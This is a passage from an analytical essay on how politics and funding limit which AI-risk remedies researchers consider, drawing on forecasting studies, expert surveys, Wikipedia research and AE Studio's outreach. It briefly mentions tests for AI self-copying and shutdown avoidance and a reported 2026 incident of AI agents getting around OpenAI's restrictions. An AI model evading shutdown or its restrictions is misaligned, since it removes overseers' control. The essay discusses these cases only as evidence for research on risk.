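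The test can also indicate a filter where there is none. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with safety ideas were also the least worried about catastrophe. If familiarity correlates with politics in some group, politics will seem to explain verdicts that actually depend on knowledge. Even a well-measured political effect isn't necessarily an error. Two people can weigh a monitoring scheme and agree that it would cut the risk of disaster by one percentage point, but disagree about whether that is worth the loss of privacy because they value privacy differently.

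### Reversal

Someone who has weighed a proposed solution can usually say what evidence would have changed their conclusion. In 2024, a US agency advised against restricting open models and said what evidence would have changed its advice. Max More, by contrast, ranked progress above mere survival in 2000, which came close to ruling out any such evidence.

Over eight weeks in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had two groups, one worried about AI risk and one sceptical of it, look for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics wanted demonstrations like this because theoretical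 arguments had not convinced them. The worried group said it would worry less if years passed without such abilities appearing.

But the typical estimates hardly moved closer together. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The institute expected that answering one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments was not the main reason. Scholars who have run studies jointly with their opponents report modest changes too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that no one's had, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

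A small change in a sceptic's estimate doesn't prove she is stubborn. If she starts at 0.1% and sees evidence that is ten times as likely when AI is that dangerous as when it isn't, she should move to about 1%, which still leaves her a sceptic. But it is easy to name evidence that would change one's mind, and an opponent of a treaty can name something that will never happen, such as every government opening all its military bases. Researchers should therefore ask for evidence that could appear within a few years, record how much each person expects it to change their estimate, and check later. The 2026 incident in which AI agents got around OpenAI's restrictions seems close to what the sceptics asked for. The institute could ask them whether it changed their estimates.

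Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. That may be sensible, because informed colleagues' opinions are evidence, but no one in a research community will change their mind if everyone waits for the others to do so first.

Some people refuse on moral grounds to name any evidence that would change their minds, as opponents of mass surveillance may. Asking for such evidence reveals this, but people have to use moral argument to judge the refusal.

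### Objections to the tests

Biased reasoning can lead to a true conclusion. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. Suppose a researcher thinks a ban is as likely to fail as to work, and becomes more pessimistic after reading a critic. If she then learns that the critic would have rejected any ban, she should go back to even odds, but she has no reason to become confident that the ban would work. Someone still has to evaluate the ban itself, and may find that the critic was right.

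Political beliefs can also reflect experience, such as a strategist's knowledge of treaties that rivals secretly broke. Someone who distrusts a proposal because of its sponsor may be drawing on such knowledge without saying so. A researcher can ask them to explain what they fear, then change the part of the proposal that raises that fear. If a libertarian fears permanent powers, a law that expires after three years should worry him less. If a strategist fears secret cheating, she should object less to a treaty with strong inspections. If no such change weakens the objection, it probably isn't based on experience.

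People also use accusations of ideological bias to discredit opponents. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive to people who were told it was biased against their party. Accusing a researcher of bias could likewise make her less persuasive, regardless of the quality of her arguments. People make such accusations selectively, too. According to Javdani and Chang, MacCoun and Paletz found that their participants, especially conservatives, tended to attribute liberal findings to the researcher's liberalism, but were less likely to attribute conservative findings to the researcher's conservatism.

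Motives for bias are easy to find on any side. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's results suspected the worried group of bias because, if AI safety researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history. A critic could answer that professional forecasters have reputations to protect. Neither motive changes the probability of a catastrophe. An accuser should therefore say which test a verdict failed and publish the comparison, so that others can check it. A researcher accused of asking for a precedent in one case but not in another can answer the charge, which she can't do if she is only called a libertarian.

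Whoever runs the test has politics too. Javdani and Chang are open critics of mainstream economics, and they chose the statements and authors and interpreted the results. Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the AI safety field, paid for the Forecasting Research Institute's project, and Open Philanthropy staff recommended some of the worried participants. Neither fact makes the results wrong, but a tester who wants to halt AI development may look for filters only among people who oppose a halt.

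Opponents can reduce this danger by designing a test together. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025) used this approach to study whether political ideology affects how much people revise their beliefs in response to evidence. Its two preregistered studies had 6,181 participants in all. In the monitoring example, before anyone sees an answer, a supporter and an opponent of a treaty could agree on the wording of the plan, the placebo questions and the size of gap that would count as a filter. They should also test one remedy that each side favours, since someone who tests only the other side's remedies can't tell whether her own side would do any better.

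## How can a research group find the remedies it has missed?

Nobody can evaluate a remedy that hasn't been proposed. A research group can look for missing remedies by making a deliberately broad list, bringing in people with different politics, or finding out what its members are afraid to work on. People have tried all three, but seldom for this purpose, so most of the evidence that these methods would help is indirect.

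### Making the list

*Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, from about 2018, is one of the broadest lists. In it, Turchin and Denkenberger set out to collect every known way of protecting the whole world from dangerous AI. They separated these global solutions from local ones, which make a single AI system safe. Alignment is local, because one company can align its own model while another builds a dangerous one. Most of the proposals in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey were also local by this standard.

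Turchin and Denkenberger then sorted the global solutions by how many superintelligent AIs would exist: none, one or many. A fourth class covered superintelligence that includes humans, for example through brain implants. Sorting by number helps a research group find gaps, because the group can ask how the world might reach each outcome. Under "one", they discussed an "AI Nanny", a limited AI that would keep order while people worked out how to build something better. Under "many", AIs would police each other. Under "none", they listed a ban, closing the world's 200 or so chip factories, extensive regulation and nuclear attack.

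The paper's conclusion rejects the whole "none" class as "immoral and ineffective". It argues that a ban would be ineffective because no world authority could enforce it. But it raises moral objections only to destructive methods such as nuclear attack, and it counts a world with an enforced ban among the acceptable outcomes. It rejects extensive regulation along with bombing laboratories because it puts both in the same class. The scheme sorts remedies by how many AIs would exist, so it also has no place for liability law or worker bargaining, which affect who pays for harm and who makes decisions.

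A group can also ask experts, but their answers depend on the questions. In 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues reported in *New Survey* what 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society thought of 50 safety practices. On average, the experts agreed with every practice, and only 4.5% of ratings expressed disagreement. But every statement they rated was about what "AGI labs", the companies trying to build AGI, should do, so four of the five remedies in dispute appeared only as voluntary acts by a company, and the fifth did not appear.

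| Remedy | What the survey asked about | What it did not ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | Companies pausing if they detect sufficiently dangerous abilities | A government or a treaty ordering a halt |
| Compute monitoring | Companies registering large training runs with a government | Inspectors checking chips and data centres |
| Licensing | Companies notifying a government before release | A regulator refusing permission |
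| Open release | Companies withholding weights unless they can show that release is safe | A law restricting release |
| International AI authority | Nothing | Governments creating one |

An expert could agree that a company should pause when it finds dangerous abilities, yet oppose a law forcing it to. Schuett and colleagues wanted to identify good practice for companies, so it was reasonable to survey experts only about that. Respondents suggested 50 more practices, as many as were on the original list. But a politician who hears that experts agree about nearly everything may not realise that nobody asked them about treaties or licences.

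A new list of remedies can inherit the limits of the lists it draws on. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) combined 13 documents, including the survey by Schuett and colleagues, into a database of 831 measures. They defined a mitigation as any action that makes a risk less likely or less harmful, which would include a treaty. Yet none of their 23 subcategories is for treaties, licences or government-ordered pauses. One US government document and one British government document together supplied 45% of the entries. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their sources concentrated on organisations that develop or deploy AI and paid less attention to regulators, users and affected communities. Their categories accommodate 98% of the entries, but this figure measures only how well the categories fit those sources.

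Saeri and colleagues tried sorting the measures by who would carry them out, but chose a scheme that fit more of them. Sorting by actor would have made the gap easier to see, because the row for groups of governments would probably have been almost empty. A list based on other sources can fill such a row. LawAI's *Advanced AI governance* (2023), a review of the literature on governing AI, includes licensing, temporary pauses and permanent pauses. A group without time for a new review could ask, for each measure on its existing list, who else could carry it out.

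### Counting the work

Once a group has a list of remedies, it can count the work on each one instead of relying on an impression. In April 2025, a LessWrong post, *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, called it surprising that the forum barely addressed governance and outreach. One commenter classified the forum's AI posts and found that 34% were clearly about governance or relevant to it, and another 12% might be. So the forum was not neglecting governance, though it could still have been neglecting particular remedies.

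A group looking for neglected remedies needs to count papers, salaries and grants, which show what people are working on. Entries in policy documents show what their authors recommend, which can be different. Only nine of the 831 entries in the database are about alignment, although it is among the most heavily studied subjects in AI safety. The group should also record whether anyone has analysed a remedy, drafted the rules for it or tried it out, because dozens of papers may mention a remedy that nobody has developed.

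Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, show how a field can check its list of remedies against another field's. They collected 3,555 papers, about half on AI safety and half on AI ethics, and listed the risks and mitigations in each field. The ethics list had 79 kinds of mitigation and the safety list had 70. One of the researchers then labelled every paper using both lists. Almost no safety papers covered methods that involve affected people in design, and no ethics papers covered monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Only safety papers tried to imagine the world after AGI. However, both lists came from published research, so both would miss a remedy that neither field studies.

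Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also put 95.4% of the papers in a class they call disengagement, which they describe as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions between the fields. But their scores measure only how much a paper discusses the other field and combines that field's ideas with its own, so a paper on a technique for finding software bugs would count as disengaged even if its authors had never heard of the dispute. An AI model assigned the scores, and its agreement with the researchers was at first modest, at 0.48 on one scale and 0.38 on the other, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not an independent check.

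Most neglected remedies probably deserve neglect, but a quick look at many of them can still be worthwhile. Suppose a group finds 40 neglected remedies, and each has an independent 3% chance of being worth serious study. The chance that at least one is worth studying is 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, or about 70%. If screening each remedy takes a week, one researcher can screen all 40 in less than a year. This assumes that a week is long enough to recognise a good remedy, and that the researcher doesn't share the politics that kept the remedies from being considered.

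### Politically mixed groups

The best-known evidence that mixed politics improves a group's work comes from Wikipedia. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied more than 230,000 English-language articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), based on how much text the editor had added to articles about American liberalism and American conservatism. They measured how widely the politics of each article's editors varied and graded the article's quality with an algorithm.

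Shi and colleagues found that articles whose editors had more varied politics tended to be better, even after they controlled for length, number of edits and the editors' experience. A one-unit increase in variance multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for political articles and 2 for the others. But one unit is the full range of the scale, from a team that agrees completely to one split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04, and an increase of that size would raise the odds of a higher grade by about 12% for political articles and 3% for scientific ones.

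Shi and colleagues also analysed the pages where editors discuss changes. The third of teams whose politics varied most argued more and used a wider range of words than the third that varied least, but they covered a slightly narrower range of subjects. That may help a group judge a remedy someone has already proposed, but it gives little reason to expect that a mixed group will think of more remedies.

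Balance also seemed to matter. Discussions were less hostile when the sides were evenly matched. Lone editors who challenged like-minded groups had bitter conflicts and were often banned. So few alignment researchers are conservative that a project recruiting one would probably have a lone dissenter rather than a balanced team.

The study can't show that mixed politics caused the better articles, because editors chose what to work on, and those willing to cooperate with opponents may be unusual people. Wikipedia also has only one article on each subject, so opponents have to agree on a text, while researchers who disagree can publish separate papers. Wikipedia has neutrality rules and administrators who enforce them, but these didn't stop a group of nationalist administrators from controlling the Croatian edition for about a decade. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023),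 which compares that edition with related ones, treats political division among the Serbian edition's editors as a strength.

Roytburg and Miller want AI conferences to create the kind of pressure to cooperate that exists on Wikipedia. They propose sessions that accept only papers co-written by technical and social scientists, with reviewers from both groups. Mixing reviewers might reduce the political bias found in earlier experiments on peer review. But a social scientist and an engineer may have the same politics, so a group looking for remedies it has missed for political reasons would have to deliberately recruit people with different politics.

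### Working with an opponent

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together, as an alternative to publishing hostile replies. These projects sometimes change a few beliefs, but that doesn't uncover missed remedies, because opponents can design a test only for a remedy that at least one of them has already named.

A group could adapt the method by having each side list the remedies it thinks the other has ignored. Each side would then spend a fixed time developing the strongest version of one remedy from the other's list before criticising it. A libertarian might have to design a licensing office that couldn't easily expand its powers, and a supporter of licensing might have to design a private insurance system. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend similar exercises, including debates and workshops where opponents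 challenge each other.

The ideological Turing test checks whether people understand an opponent's position well enough to pass as someone who holds it. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it in 2011 and named it after Alan Turing's test, in which a computer tries to pass as a person in a written conversation. In Caplan's version, a libertarian might answer a set of questions as a progressive would. Progressive judges then try to tell her answers from those of real progressives, and she passes if they do no better than chance.

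The test needs enough judges to be informative. Suppose ten judges each see her answers beside a real progressive's. If they are only guessing, about five will identify her correctly. Nine or more would be right by luck only about 1% of the time, so that result would show that she had clearly failed. Seven or more would be right by luck about 17% of the time, so that result would be inconclusive.

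To find missing remedies, the organisers could ask respondents which five remedies they would study first. A safety researcher pretending to be a progressive might name rules against biased hiring software but forget antitrust law. Her omissions would show which remedies she didn't know progressives wanted. But passing the test wouldn't show that she weighs their remedies fairly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, understanding the other side's arguments did little to bring the two groups' estimates together. Most attempts at Caplan's test have been informal contests run by bloggers, including one between atheists and Christians, and they provide little evidence that the test changes what anyone studies.

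### What AE Studio added and dropped

AE Studio tried reaching people with different politics. Before the 2024 election, its staff began making the case for alignment research to Republican members of Congress, their aides and researchers at think tanks. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, a LessWrong post from that November, describes what they learned. They presented preventing human extinction as conservative in the most basic sense, because it preserves what people already have. They also focused on helping officials understand AI before asking for particular policies.

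According to the post, once officials grasped how powerful AI might become, they began to suggest remedies themselves, such as having the Pentagon prepare for AGI and giving more money to the government's AI safety institute. AE Studio mainly proposed a research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, in which government and companies would fund many unconventional approaches to alignment. Its spring 2024 survey had asked researchers to rate technical directions, so talking to officials shifted the discussion from what to study to how the state could pay for it.

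But AE Studio also played down remedies that it expected Republicans to dislike. Its staff wrote in the post that a conservative approach doesn't require slowing progress or avoiding open release, and that open models had helped alignment research. They also argued that the incoming government would not tolerate safety measures that made AI much less capable, and hoped to find measures that made it both safer and more useful. This was a forecast about politicians and didn't address whether a slowdown would reduce the risk. Most of the alignment researchers AE Studio had surveyed that spring supported a slowdown.

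The forecast was also too simple. Eleven months later, Steve Bannon joined the call to prohibit superintelligence, and in 2026 some Republicans in Congress sponsored or backed bills to regulate advanced AI. A commenter on the post pointed out that Ronald Reagan had negotiated arms-control agreements with the Soviet Union, and argued that a strong Republican president could sign agreements that served American interests. The post had not proposed a treaty. When a group adapts its remedies to a new audience, it may drop some that the audience would have accepted.

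AE Studio also had a financial interest in the remedy it added. In a footnote, its staff say they were reluctant to ask for money for neglected approaches because the company does such research, but changed their minds after people advised them to be more direct. This interest doesn't make the proposal bad, and disclosing it lets others allow for it. A group that wants to know what conservatives would add should still ask them before showing them a preferred remedy. AE Studio says the work needs genuine conservatives, not people pretending to be conservative.

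### Critics and their funders

A group can have the right people and still miss remedies if those people are afraid to speak. Cremer and Kemp described such fears in their 2021 forum post about criticising existential risk studies. They published version 28 of their paper, after more than 20 people had reviewed it. They wrote that they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors in the disputes over it, and that reviewers demanded far more proof for their paper than for papers closer to the field's usual views.

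Senior scholars privately told Cremer and Kemp that criticising central figures could make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether this fear was justified. Some of these scholars also tried to stop their paper from being published. Many effective altruists privately thanked Cremer and Kemp for making arguments they would not have dared to publish themselves.

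Funders replied in the comments. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, said he was keen to fund or otherwise encourage in-depth criticism. Another grant-maker wrote that such criticism would not count against its authors or their institutions. A third commenter said that anyone who had warned of trouble with Open Philanthropy "didn't speak for" it. This is good evidence that some important funders did not intend to punish critics. But the replies came after publication, too late to reassure anyone who had already dropped a similar project.

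Other readers thought the paper had provoked hostility because it was poorly argued. One said it tried to cover too much and asserted claims without defending them. This reader argued that funders may reasonably stop supporting people who keep making bad arguments, but conceded that it is hard to tell a wrong criticism from one that merely challenges the prevailing view. A funder who mistakes such a challenge for a bad argument will believe she is protecting the quality of research.

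Even a full record of rejected grant applications would miss researchers who never applied. A group could learn about some of them by asking its members anonymously what they work on now and what they would study with a guaranteed salary for three years. If many would switch to treaties or public ownership, money or reputation may be holding them back. They could also have ordinary reasons, such as a lack of jobs in those subjects.

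Cremer and Kemp wanted effective altruists to break up large funding bodies and rely less on money from technology billionaires. Having several funders can help even if none of them acts badly. Suppose each funder has a 70% chance of turning down a proposal for reasons unrelated to its merits. With one funder, the proposal has a 30% chance of getting money. With five funders who decide independently, the chance that at least one will pay is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The Future of Life Institute, for example, didn't need Open Philanthropy's approval to publish its 2023 pause letter. But if five funders hire from the same community and consult the same advisers, their decisions won't be independent, and if one rejects a proposal, the others probably will too.
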